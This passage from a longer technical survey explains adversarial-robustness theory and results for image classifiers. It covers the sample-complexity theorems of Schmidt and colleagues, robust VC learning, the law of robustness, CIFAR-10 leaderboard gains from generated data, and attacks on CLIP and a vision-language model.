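Here θ is the centre of the +1 class (not a model's internal settings, as in some earlier formulas), −θ is the centre of the other class, and *g* is normal random noise, independent in each coordinate. Schmidt and colleagues give θ a length of √*d*, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. They let the noise level σ grow in proportion to *d*^(1/4), which is about the most noise that still allows learning from one labelled example.

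An attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε. Schmidt and colleagues prove three results:

- One example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a list of weights *w*, then classifies a new point *x* by the sign of *w*·*x*.
- About ε²√*d* examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy, for any ε up to 1/4. If ε is below about *d*^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough.
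- With fewer than about ε²√*d*/log *d* examples, no learning algorithm can expect a robust accuracy much above 50%. A classifier that always gives the same answer achieves that much.

So for a fixed ε, the extra data needed for robustness grows like √*d*, up to a logarithmic factor. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values each, so √*d* is about 55. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, *d* is 150,528 and √*d* is about 388.

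### Where the √*d* comes from

The learner multiplies each of the *n* examples by its label and averages the results to get its weights *w*. Each weight equals the matching coordinate of θ plus noise of size σ/√*n*, so the weights have a typical size of √(1 + σ²/*n*).

The margin of a new example is *y*(*w*·*x*), which is positive when the classifier is right. Its average is about θ·θ = *d*. The attacker does best by pushing every coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖*w*‖₁. That is at most about ε*d*√(1 + σ²/*n*). The average margin therefore stays positive if

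$$1>\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}\,,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}\approx\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$$

Since σ² is proportional to √*d*, this gives the ε²√*d* of the theorem. (The noise in the new example itself raises the requirement a little.)

The errors in *w* do little harm on ordinary examples, because they point in random directions and mostly cancel in the sum *w*·*x*. But an attacker can exploit every nonzero weight, whether or not it reflects a real difference between the classes. More data shrinks the weights that are only noise.

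With *d* = 150,528 and ε = 1/4, the most noise at which one example still gives 99% accuracy is σ = 12.9, by this kind of estimate. The noise in each value is then about 50 times as large as the attack. Even so, the attack removes more than twice the average margin of a classifier learned from one example, so the classifier fails on almost every input. About 20 examples are enough to raise robust accuracy to 99%. With *d* = 3,072 and σ set in the same way, about 6 are enough.

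### Why no algorithm can do better

That calculation covers only one way of learning. For the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ itself at random, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and ask what anyone could know about it after *n* examples. The best estimate of θ has coordinates of typical size

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}$$

When *n* is small, the coordinates of the estimate are close to zero. If all of them are below ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from every +1 example and add it to every −1 example. The two altered classes then look identical to someone who has seen only the training examples, so any classifier is right half of the time on average. The logarithm enters because the attack needs every coordinate to be below ε, and the largest of *d* random coordinates is about √(2 log *d*) times the typical size.

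This attack depends on the training examples but not on the classifier. One fixed alteration per class works against any model trained on those examples, which may explain why adversarial examples found for one network often fool another. Moving the class centres by the same amount has the same effect as altering individual examples. Schmidt and colleagues point out that their bound therefore also covers the worst distribution shift within the limits. It does not cover shifts such as a new photographer or a new country, since nobody chose those to be as harmful as possible.

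### What the constants do to the bound

The theorem describes how the data requirement grows with *d*, but the constants in its proof make the lower bound very weak at the size of real pictures. It therefore doesn't support multiplying ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures by 388 to estimate how much data robustness needs.

Under the full condition in the appendix, learning fails if *n* is at most ε²σ²/(8 log *d*). In the example above, with 150,528 values, this limit is about 0.1 examples, so the bound doesn't rule out learning from a single example. With σ set the same way and ε = 1/4, the bound exceeds one example only for inputs with more than about 26 million values. The guarantee in the other direction is also loose. It shows that 4√*d* examples, or about 1,550, are enough for robust accuracy, but only for data with a twentieth of the noise.

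The theorem still holds, and the rough calculation suggests that robustness does need extra data at ordinary picture sizes. The theorem shows that robustness can be harder to learn than accuracy even when the data is very simple. Schmidt and colleagues add that any more complicated problem that contains the Gaussian model as a special case is at least as hard. But classifying photographs may not be such a problem. The noise could be much lower relative to the differences between classes, or an algorithm could work for the kinds of θ that real pictures have and fail for most others. Such an algorithm would need built-in assumptions that fit real pictures, and convolutional networks already have some.

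Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi had earlier proved limits on robustness that hold for every classifier, even one with unlimited data. Schmidt and colleagues object that those limits also apply to human vision, although people easily recognise most of the pictures that fool networks. A limit that comes from too few examples avoids this objection because it allows some observers to be more robust than others.

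### A model in which robustness costs nothing extra

The second model uses values that are either +1 or −1, like the nearly black or white pixels of a scanned page. The two classes have opposite ideal patterns, and each value in an example matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. When *d* is 3,072 and each value matches about 67% of the time, one training example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy.

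Here too, linear classifiers need many examples to be robust, roughly √*d* up to a logarithmic factor for attacks of a size close to τ. If the attack size ε is greater than 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data it is trained on.

But thresholding the values before classification removes the problem. This step replaces each non-negative value with +1 and each negative value with −1. If an attacker with ε = 0.9 changes a value from −1 to −0.1, thresholding turns it back into −1. The same happens to every other value, so the classifier receives the original example. With this step, one training example gives 99% robust accuracy against any ε below 1.

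The two models are about equally hard to learn in the ordinary sense, but robustness requires about √*d* times more data in one and no extra data in the other. Ordinary accuracy therefore doesn't predict how much data robustness requires. In the second model, the right form of classifier also achieves robustness that unlimited data alone cannot.

### Subsampling three datasets

Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same patterns in real images from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers, with more than 600,000 training photographs), and CIFAR-10. They trained networks adversarially on random subsets of increasing size, each containing the previous one, and tested them with a 20-step gradient attack. For each subset and attack strength, they reported the best result over several training budgets and, on SVHN, two network sizes, to measure the dataset rather than one particular network.

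On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took far more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. SVHN was large enough to show that ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. In line with the theory, a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose images are far from black and white. On MNIST, thresholding alone gave nearly the best known robustness at ε = 0.1.

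The most informative result is from the full CIFAR-10 training set, where an adversarially trained network classified almost all of its training pictures correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test pictures. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90%, with only a small gap between training and test pictures. The CIFAR-10 network was therefore flexible enough to be robust on its 50,000 training pictures, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones, as we would expect if it had too little data.

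The training procedure also contributes to the gap between robust performance on training and test pictures, so a shortage of data isn't the only possible cause. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes robust overfitting, in which longer adversarial training keeps improving the robust loss on training pictures while robust performance on test pictures gets worse. A curve that is still rising at 50,000 pictures also doesn't show how high it would go with more, so later experiments added millions of unlabelled and synthetic pictures to CIFAR-10.

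### Data can be necessary without being enough

A lower bound gives an amount of data below which robust learning fails. It doesn't guarantee that robust learning is possible with that amount, let alone that ordinary training would achieve it.

In the Gaussian model, the average of the examples becomes robust once there are enough of them, without any adversarial training. But this depends on the assumption that θ has length √*d*, so that a typical coordinate of the class centre has size 1, at least four times the size of the attack. The result changes if some coordinates carry only a weak signal.

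Suppose 100 coordinates have a class centre of 1 and 10,000 have a class centre of 0.1, with σ = 3 and ε = 0.25. With unlimited data, ordinary training produces the most accurate classifier, which weights each coordinate by its class centre. Its average margin is 100 + 100 = 200, but the attacker can remove 0.25 × (100 + 1,000) = 275. A classifier that uses only the first 100 coordinates has an average margin of 100, and the attacker can remove 25.

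| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinates, as ordinary training would weight them | 99.9999 | 4 |
| Strong coordinates only | 99.96 | 99.4 |

More data would not make the first classifier robust, because it is already based on perfect knowledge of the distribution. Ordinary training uses the weak coordinates because they help slightly on average, but the attacker exploits them together. Training has to penalise worst-case errors to avoid relying on these coordinates. The subsampling experiments don't contradict this. Their robust networks were trained adversarially, so the results provide little evidence about what ordinary training gains from more pictures.

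### Examples without labels

Labels are usually the expensive part of a dataset. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues and, separately, Alayrac and colleagues proved that in the Gaussian model, most of the extra examples needed for robustness can be unlabeled.

A classifier trained on one labelled example can already classify new points with 99% accuracy, so the learner uses it to label a large unlabelled collection. The learner then averages the collection as if the labels were correct. The 1% of wrong labels cancel an equal number of right ones, which leaves about 98% of θ plus noise that shrinks as the collection grows. Shortening θ by 2% doesn't change its direction, so the result is nearly as good as if someone had labelled everything by hand.

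This works because a classifier in the model needs few examples to reach high ordinary accuracy. If the first classifier were right only 60% of the time, the average would keep 20% of θ, and the learner would need about 25 times as many examples to reduce the noise to the same proportion. The theorem also requires the unlabelled examples to come from the same two clouds, so it doesn't cover pictures from another source.

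### When more data lowers ordinary accuracy

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for both the Gaussian and the Bernoulli model that more data can widen the gap between adversarially trained models and standard ones. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) shows that the effect of more data depends on the strength of the adversary used in training. With a weak adversary, more data always helps. With a medium one, the error can fall, rise and then fall again as data is added. With a strong one, more data hurts, except perhaps at the very beginning.

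Both papers measure error on unaltered test examples, so they show that more data can reduce the ordinary accuracy of adversarially trained models, not that it can make them less robust.

A small example shows how more data can make an adversarially trained classifier less accurate on ordinary examples. With a simple loss function, adversarial training makes a linear classifier ignore any coordinate whose estimated class centre is smaller than ε in magnitude, because an attacker could reverse it. If every class centre is 0.2 and ε is 0.25, then with unlimited data every estimate is exactly 0.2, so the classifier ignores every coordinate and can only guess. With little data, the estimates scatter. If their standard deviation is 0.2, about 40% of them exceed 0.25 and only about 1% fall below −0.25. The classifier does well on ordinary examples only because these overestimates make it keep mostly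 useful coordinates.

Neither classifier is robust, since an attacker with this budget can reverse every coordinate. The extra data only made it clear that robustness was impossible on this task. Whether real networks behave like this depends on how many of their useful features are weaker than the attack, which theorems about linear classifiers can't establish. Chen and colleagues also work out when more data starts to narrow the gap, so even in their models the harm need not be permanent.

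### Guarantees that hold for any distribution

The Gaussian model fixes the distribution and allows any classifier, whereas another branch of learning theory fixes a class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and studies how many examples are enough for any distribution. That number depends on the class's VC dimension, here called *v*, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers of the kind used above, *v* equals *d*. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, ordinary learning needs about *v*/α examples to reach an error rate of α.

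Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro gave the first general answer for robust learning in 2019. They proved that every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever alterations the attacker may make. However, their bound on the number of examples needed could be exponential in *v*, and the learner had to be "improper", meaning that it may return something outside the class, such as a majority vote of several classifiers. They showed that this freedom is necessary by constructing a class with *v* = 1 on which every learner that returns a single member of the class, as adversarial training does, fails however many examples it gets.

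Two preprints from 2026 replaced the exponential bound and showed that robust learning in this setting needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) prove in different ways that about *v*/α examples are enough when some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. The second paper also achieves the same rate as ordinary learning when no classifier is perfect.

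Both methods train many robust classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. In the version by Hanneke and Shaeiri, each part keeps every example with probability 1/2. The proof for the case with a perfect classifier asks how often the vote fails on an example that was left out:

1. Suppose there are *q* examples on which the vote fails when they are left out. For each one, pick an alteration that fools the vote. At least half of the classifiers trained without that example get the alteration wrong.
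2. It follows by counting that at least 1/16 of all the classifiers are wrong on at least *q*/5 of these alterations.
3. A classifier is never wrong on an alteration of an example that it trained on. So each of those classifiers must have left out every example that it gets wrong, and the chance of leaving out *q*/5 particular examples is only 1 in 2^(*q*/5).
4. A class with a small VC dimension can produce only a limited number of different patterns of errors. There are too few patterns to make up for such small chances unless *q* is at most 60*v*.

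A learner with *m* examples therefore fails on at most 60*v* of them when they are left out, so its error rate on new examples is at most about 60*v*/*m*.

This result is compatible with that of Schmidt and colleagues, although Hanneke and Shaeiri call the contrast striking. A guarantee for every distribution has to cover the hardest one, where even ordinary learning needs on the order of *d* examples. The Gaussian model is a very easy distribution, where ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √*d*. Both numbers are below *d*, so robustness can greatly increase the data needed on an easy distribution without adding to the worst-case requirement.

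Like the old bound, the new guarantee is not usable for estimating how many photographs a model needs. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, 60*v* is about 184,000, so the guarantee is vacuous until the training set is more than three times the size of CIFAR-10's. Modern networks usually have a far larger VC dimension, so they would need even more data.

The number of separately trained classifiers a vote needs depends on a second measure of the class, its dual VC dimension. In the hardest cases this number is 2^(*v*+1) − 1. Montasser also proves that for any learner that uses fewer training runs, there is a class and a distribution on which its robust error exceeds 20% with a probability of at least 1/3, even with unlimited examples. These classes are artificial, and for linear classifiers the dual VC dimension is no larger than *v*. But the theorem rules out the general claim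 that enough data will make adversarial training work. Hanneke and Shaeiri recommend future work on whether voting helps real networks, which remains an open question.

### Protection against most changes

All of these theorems require a classifier to withstand every permitted alteration. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a weaker goal, probabilistic robustness, which allows a classifier to fail on a small fraction ρ of the alterations to each example. The work constructs a class of classifiers for which probabilistic robustness needs no more data than ordinary learning, even when ρ is tiny, while full robustness needs far more.

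In such a class, most of the data is needed to find and remove the last few errors, which are the ones an attacker would search for. The weaker goal may be the sensible one for protection against bad weather or a dirty lens, where nobody is searching for those errors.

### How large the model has to be

Extra data also has to fit into a model. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved what they call a universal law of robustness. It uses the Lipschitz constant *L* of a function, which is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A function with a small *L* is smooth, so a small alteration can't change its output much. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, summarises the law as follows. If a model with *p* parameters fits *n* noisy examples of *d* values more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, then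 *L* is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The proof is a counting argument, like those for the theorems on voting. A given function with Lipschitz constant *L* matches the random noise in *n* labels with probability roughly *e* to the power −*nd*/*L*². A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly *e*^*p* distinct functions, ignoring logarithms. So one of them can be expected to match the noise only if *p* is at least *nd*/*L*², and rearranging this inequality gives the law.

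A model needs about *n* parameters to fit the examples, but about *nd* to fit them smoothly, with *L* around 1. For CIFAR-10, *nd* is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. For ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, it is about 190 billion, nearly nine times the size of ViT-22B. The law also implies that more data can make smoothness harder to achieve. If the training set doubles and the model stays the same size, the lower limit on *L* rises by 41%.

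These figures should not be taken literally either, because they leave out constants and logarithms and treat every pixel value as a separate dimension. The law applies only to models that fit the noise, so a network that does not learn the wrong labels of mislabelled pictures need not obey it. The law also requires the parameters to stay within a reasonable size. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) reports that Bubeck and Sellke themselves constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights that break the law. The same paper proves that two-layer networks obey it, up to a logarithm, even with unlimited weights, so a smooth fit takes about one neuron per training example.

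Isoperimetry is the condition that matters most for photographs. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains it as the requirement that any smooth function of the data stays close to its average value almost all the time. Normally distributed random noise has this property, but it is unclear whether photographs do, just as it is unclear whether they are "concentrated" in the sense of the geometric theorems. Peter shows that a weaker form of the property suffices if the model is large enough, and extends the law to models with several outputs and to examples that are not independent.

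Without any such condition, the known limit is very weak. More and colleagues cite a proof that for arbitrary data *L* must grow at least like *n*^(1/*d*), which hardly changes with the size of the dataset when *d* is large. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 pictures of 3,072 values each, *n*^(1/*d*) is 1.004, and for a billion such pictures it would be 1.007.

A smooth fit also doesn't guarantee robustness on new pictures. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two open, and More and colleagues examine it. A smooth function that fits noisy labels perfectly is robust on its training examples, but its squared error on new examples can't be lower than the noise in their labels. With a noise level of 0.1 and an attack that can change the output by at most 0.1, the worst-case squared error is at most 0.01 on the training examples and at least 0.1 on new ones. A larger model can thus be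 robust on everything it trained on and still fail elsewhere, as the CIFAR-10 network did. In a 2022 paper, Binghui Li and colleagues (a different group from the creators of LAION-C) study the same difficulty in terms of expressive power, the range of functions that a network of a given size can represent.

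## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with up to 300 million images

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network that classified almost every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Their theorem suggested that the network had too few examples, in which case more training images should narrow the gap. Researchers have been adding training images ever since, and they still test on the same 10,000 images with the same perturbation budget, 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. CIFAR-10 therefore offers an unusually long record of how extra data affects robustness to worst-case inputs.

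### From 44% to 74%

The public leaderboard RobustBench scores networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lists a lower score if someone finds a stronger attack on a particular network. Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs in 2019, Gowal and colleagues added computer-generated images in 2021, and Wang and colleagues switched to a better image generator in 2023. The largest training set so far comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. (WRN stands for wide residual network, and the two numbers after it give its depth and width.)

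| Team | Images added to the original 50,000 | Network | Parameters (millions) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, 2018 | none | WRN-34-10 | 46 | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| Carmon, 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | WRN-28-10 | 37 | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| Gowal, 2021 | 100 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| Wang, 2023 | 50 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
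| Bartoldson, 2024 | 300 million generated | WRN-94-16 | 366 | 93.7 | 73.7 |

All five networks were trained adversarially. A WRN-28-10 with ordinary training on the same leaderboard is 94.8% accurate on unaltered images and 0.0% accurate under attack.

Carmon and colleagues labelled the extra images with an ordinary classifier, as in the Gaussian model, and then used adversarial training on the full set. The best 2019 network on the leaderboard trained without extra data scored 53.1%, so the extra images seem to have added about 6 percentage points.

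The networks and training methods also changed from one row to the next, so the table overstates what the data did. The leaderboard has several versions of WRN-70-16, which make a better comparison:

| Images added for WRN-70-16 | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| Real photographs (2020) | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| 1 million generated (2021) | 88.5 | 64.2 |
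| 100 million generated (2021) | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| 50 million generated, better generator (2023) | 93.3 | 70.7 |

The first two networks come from the same paper, in which adding real photographs raised the score by almost 9 points. In 2021, using a hundred times more generated images came with a gain of only 2 points. The 2023 version used half as many images as the largest 2021 version and scored almost 5 points higher. Wang and colleagues also changed other parts of the training, but this is a first sign that the quality of generated images matters more than their number.

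### Why generated images help

It is odd that generated images help at all, because the models that generate them learned from the same 50,000 training pictures as the classifiers. RobustBench therefore lists the classifiers as using no extra data. The generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and then make new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

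Training on generated data would not improve robustness in the Gaussian model. A generator fitted to *n* examples estimates each class centre from those examples. A classifier trained on a billion samples from that generator would recover the same estimates, including their errors, and would be no more robust than one trained directly on the *n* examples. The benefit of generated data on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from something the Gaussian model leaves out.

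One likely source is that adversarial training makes poor use of a small dataset. It is prone to robust overfitting, so training for longer can make a network less robust on test pictures. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and length of training the same:

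| Share of generated images | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, 40-step attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2 | 56.9 |
| 10% | 88.9 | 62.6 |
| 50% | 93.3 | 71.3 |
| 90% | 94.4 | 73.8 |
| 100% | 94.4 | 73.6 |

A network trained only on generated images was almost 17 points more robust than one trained only on real images. The network trained on real images went through the same 50,000 pictures a thousand times and could easily have memorised them. Some of the gap may be specific to vision transformers, which easily overfit small datasets. But Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on generated images alone, and its robust accuracy of 71.7% beat the previous record, set by a network trained on both real and generated images.

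Besides supplying images, a diffusion model may improve robustness through its internal features. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a linear classifier on these features. It withstood small attacks better than an ordinary network but was far less robust than adversarially trained classifiers. The features also depended less on fine detail. This is plausible, since a model that removes noise has to identify what is in a picture even when individual pixels are unreliable. Training classifiers to imitate these features improved robustness further, even when the training set already included generated images.

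Huang and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on generated images represents pictures with fewer independent features, and that these features generalize better to new pictures. This finding describes what changes inside the network more than it explains why.

Robust accuracy has risen by more than 25 points since 2018, when it was 47%, even though the number of real CIFAR-10 photographs hasn't changed. A shortage of photographs therefore can't fully explain the 2018 result. Much of the problem was that adversarial training extracted too little from the photographs it had. The generated images come from no new places or styles, so they aren't "more diverse data" in the sense that applied to CLIP.

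### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how far this could go by training eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality by using three generators and running one of them for fewer steps. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Li and colleagues also used for LAION-C. The FID between generated and real CIFAR-10 images ranged from 35.5 for the worst images to 1.65 for the best, where zero would be perfect.

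They then fitted a formula for the loss *L* on test pictures, which combines performance with and without an attack. With their fitted values, it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower, and it rises as the images get worse. To convert loss into robust accuracy, the researchers used a straight line, roughly 1.26 − 0.75*L*.

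The record network has 366 million parameters and saw 500 million images during training, about 300 million of them distinct. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. Most of the loss is already the floor. These are the accuracies that the formula predicts as each limit is removed:

| Training | Predicted robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The record run | 74 |
| Ten times more images | 76 |
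| Unlimited images | 79 |
| Unlimited images and an unlimited network | 84 |
| The same, with perfect images | 90 |

The formula's prediction for the actual run is close to the measured 73.7%, although it predicts accuracy under a 40-step attack, which tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack. Ten times more images of the same quality would add about 2 points. Only better images could add the last 6 points before the ceiling.

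Image quality also affects how best to divide a computing budget between the network and the dataset. With good images, the two should grow at roughly the same rate. With the worst images, most of the extra computation should go into a larger network, because adding more of these images helps little.

The formula implied that the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its computing budget, and that a smaller one trained on more images would do better. In the team's test, a network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same budget, reached 71.6%, about a point more than the original network, which had 267 million.

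### The cost of reaching the ceiling

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training image needs its own attack. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this computation in forward passes, each of which runs one image through the network once. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about 3 passes per image, while an adversarial step takes about 27, including 20 for the ten steps of the attack. The record run took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train a classifier with ten categories on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

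The researchers estimate that getting robust accuracy close to the 90% ceiling would take about 10^30 operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That would take 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. By their formula, the best use of that computation would be to train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images, and robust accuracy would still be about a percentage point below the ceiling.

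These numbers are unreliable as forecasts because they extend a curve hundreds of millions of times beyond the largest run and assume that the training method and type of network stay the same. The ceiling is also uncertain. A second formula, which fitted the low-quality images better, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the ceiling at about 87%. Still, both formulas fit the existing runs well, and both suggest that more images alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better algorithms and architectures.

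### Attacked pictures that people also get wrong

The ceiling could be below 100% because the formula is flawed or because some attacked pictures are impossible to classify correctly. To find out which, three members of the research team and GPT-4, OpenAI's language model with image input, classified the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled the record network. The three people later classified the unaltered versions.

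The attack changed what many of the pictures showed. In one example, a horse came to look like a dog. The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

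In its more prominent figure, the paper estimates that people would classify about 90% of the attacked test set correctly. It assumes that they would get all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, and adds the roughly 64% of the remaining pictures that they did get right. The total, 90.46%, is very close to the predicted ceiling of 90%.

The match looks less impressive once we account for people's mistakes on the unaltered pictures. They classified roughly 89% of those correctly, about 25 points more than on the attacked versions, so they would have made about 300 of their roughly 950 errors without any attack. A better estimate of the share of pictures that the attack spoiled is therefore 7%, not 10%. The agreement with the formula may be partly luck, especially since the other formula gives 87%.

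Even so, the study changes what counts as a good score. A classifier that agreed with people about every picture would call the altered horse a dog, and the benchmark would count this as an error. The record network is 26 points short of 100%, but 17 points short of the 90% that people score. With the invalid pictures removed, the network scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%, so the gap is still 17 points. The network is closer to human performance than the leaderboard suggests, but it has not matched it.

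The 90% also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack searched for pictures that would fool the network, and people saw only the results. A search aimed at human vision might lower human accuracy much more. The ceiling for a perfectly human-like classifier could be lower than 90%, because an attack on it would look for changes that alter what people see, and might find some in pictures where the attack on the present network failed.

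The three people tested are also a very small sample from one research team, and they received little training. The team put some of the pictures into a public quiz so that others could add to the estimate. Its preliminary work also found that the weaker attacks used in training can spoil pictures. The network then has to learn, for example, that something resembling a dog is a horse, so some of the damage may be inherent to adversarial training.

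### The record since 2024

In April 2026, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues still led RobustBench with a score of 73.71%. MeanSparse, which adds a processing step to the same network, had raised the score under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but the step interfered with the gradients that the attacks rely on. An attack designed to get around it lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network.

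Wu and colleagues report higher accuracy, 74.97% under AutoAttack, for a vision transformer trained on the 50 million generated images of Wang and colleagues. RobustBench does not list this result, so it has not had the same outside scrutiny. If the result holds up, it adds to the doubts about how much the number of images matters, because the transformer used a sixth as many distinct generated images as the record network, though it went through them many times. With a fifth as much training, the same transformer scored 72.2%.

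All of these scores could fall if someone finds a better attack. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) contrasts adversarial training with certified methods, which prove for each picture that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. One such network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.2% and scores 32.6% under AutoAttack, so a better attack could lower its score by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, the network is small and classifies only 44.7% of unaltered pictures correctly.

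Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, though by less. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten most robust networks scored an average of 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5%. The record network makes about 13 times as many errors on unaltered pictures as that classifier, partly because its design is older. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust ones on this leaderboard lost an average of 7.6 points, but that average includes many early networks trained without extra images. Extra images have reduced this loss as well as raising robust accuracy, as the two versions of WRN-70-16 from 2020 show.

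### Changes outside the trained budget

The 73.7% applies only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 and is little guide to robustness against other kinds. Under the ℓ2 norm, for example, the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could use that whole budget to move a single value by 0.5, which is 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Conversely, moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, and a network that withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 changes only up to 0.03.

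This is one reason RobustBench ranks networks separately for the two norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) argues that a score in a single norm can hide serious failures, and proposes testing networks in several norms at once. Its tests use ten networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual budget.

High scores at such large budgets may not be possible, or even desirable. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than chance. At 8/255, some attacked pictures already no longer match their labels, and the share can only grow with the budget. The human accuracy that classifiers are meant to match therefore falls as the attack gets stronger, but nobody has measured how fast.

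Changes that people barely notice, such as lower contrast, are a fairer test. In experiments by Gavrikov and colleagues, adversarial training lowered an ImageNet network's score on low-contrast pictures by 54 points. The networks that Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned on fixed geometric masks learned to handle new shapes but not new colours. In both experiments, the protection depended on how closely the new change resembled the ones used in training.

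## Web-scale vision models and worst-case images

CLIP differs greatly from the CIFAR-10 networks because it trained on varied web images and its training included no attacks. The varied data helped it with sketches, artworks and odd viewpoints, but on the standard tests, such data does not protect a model from worst-case inputs without adversarial training.

### CLIP before and after an attack

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, attacked OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. They used a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. They describe changes of this size as completely imperceptible. The test used two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, with 100 steps each. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

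| Test set | Unaltered | Attacked at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| STL-10 (ten everyday categories) | 99.3 | 0.0 |

Accuracy fell to 0.0% on all the other datasets too. CLIP's high score on renditions gave it no protection when someone attacked the renditions.

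This result rules out a large benefit, but zero is the lowest possible score, so the test can't detect a small one. CLIP's training data may have moved its nearest errors slightly farther away, as the geometry of Ford and colleagues would suggest for a model that makes fewer errors on average. Testing this would require attacking CLIP models trained on different amounts of data, with attack budgets small enough for some of the models to score above zero.

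### Models that answer questions about pictures

Many vision-language models contain CLIP's image encoder. A connecting network converts the encoder's output into a form that a language model can use to write the answer. Developers often freeze the encoder while they train the rest, so its weaknesses carry over to the full model.

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, measured this in OpenFlamingo, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They scored captions with CIDEr, which counts words and phrases shared with human-written captions, gives less weight to common ones, and has no fixed maximum. They ran 500 attack steps on 1,000 pictures from each dataset.

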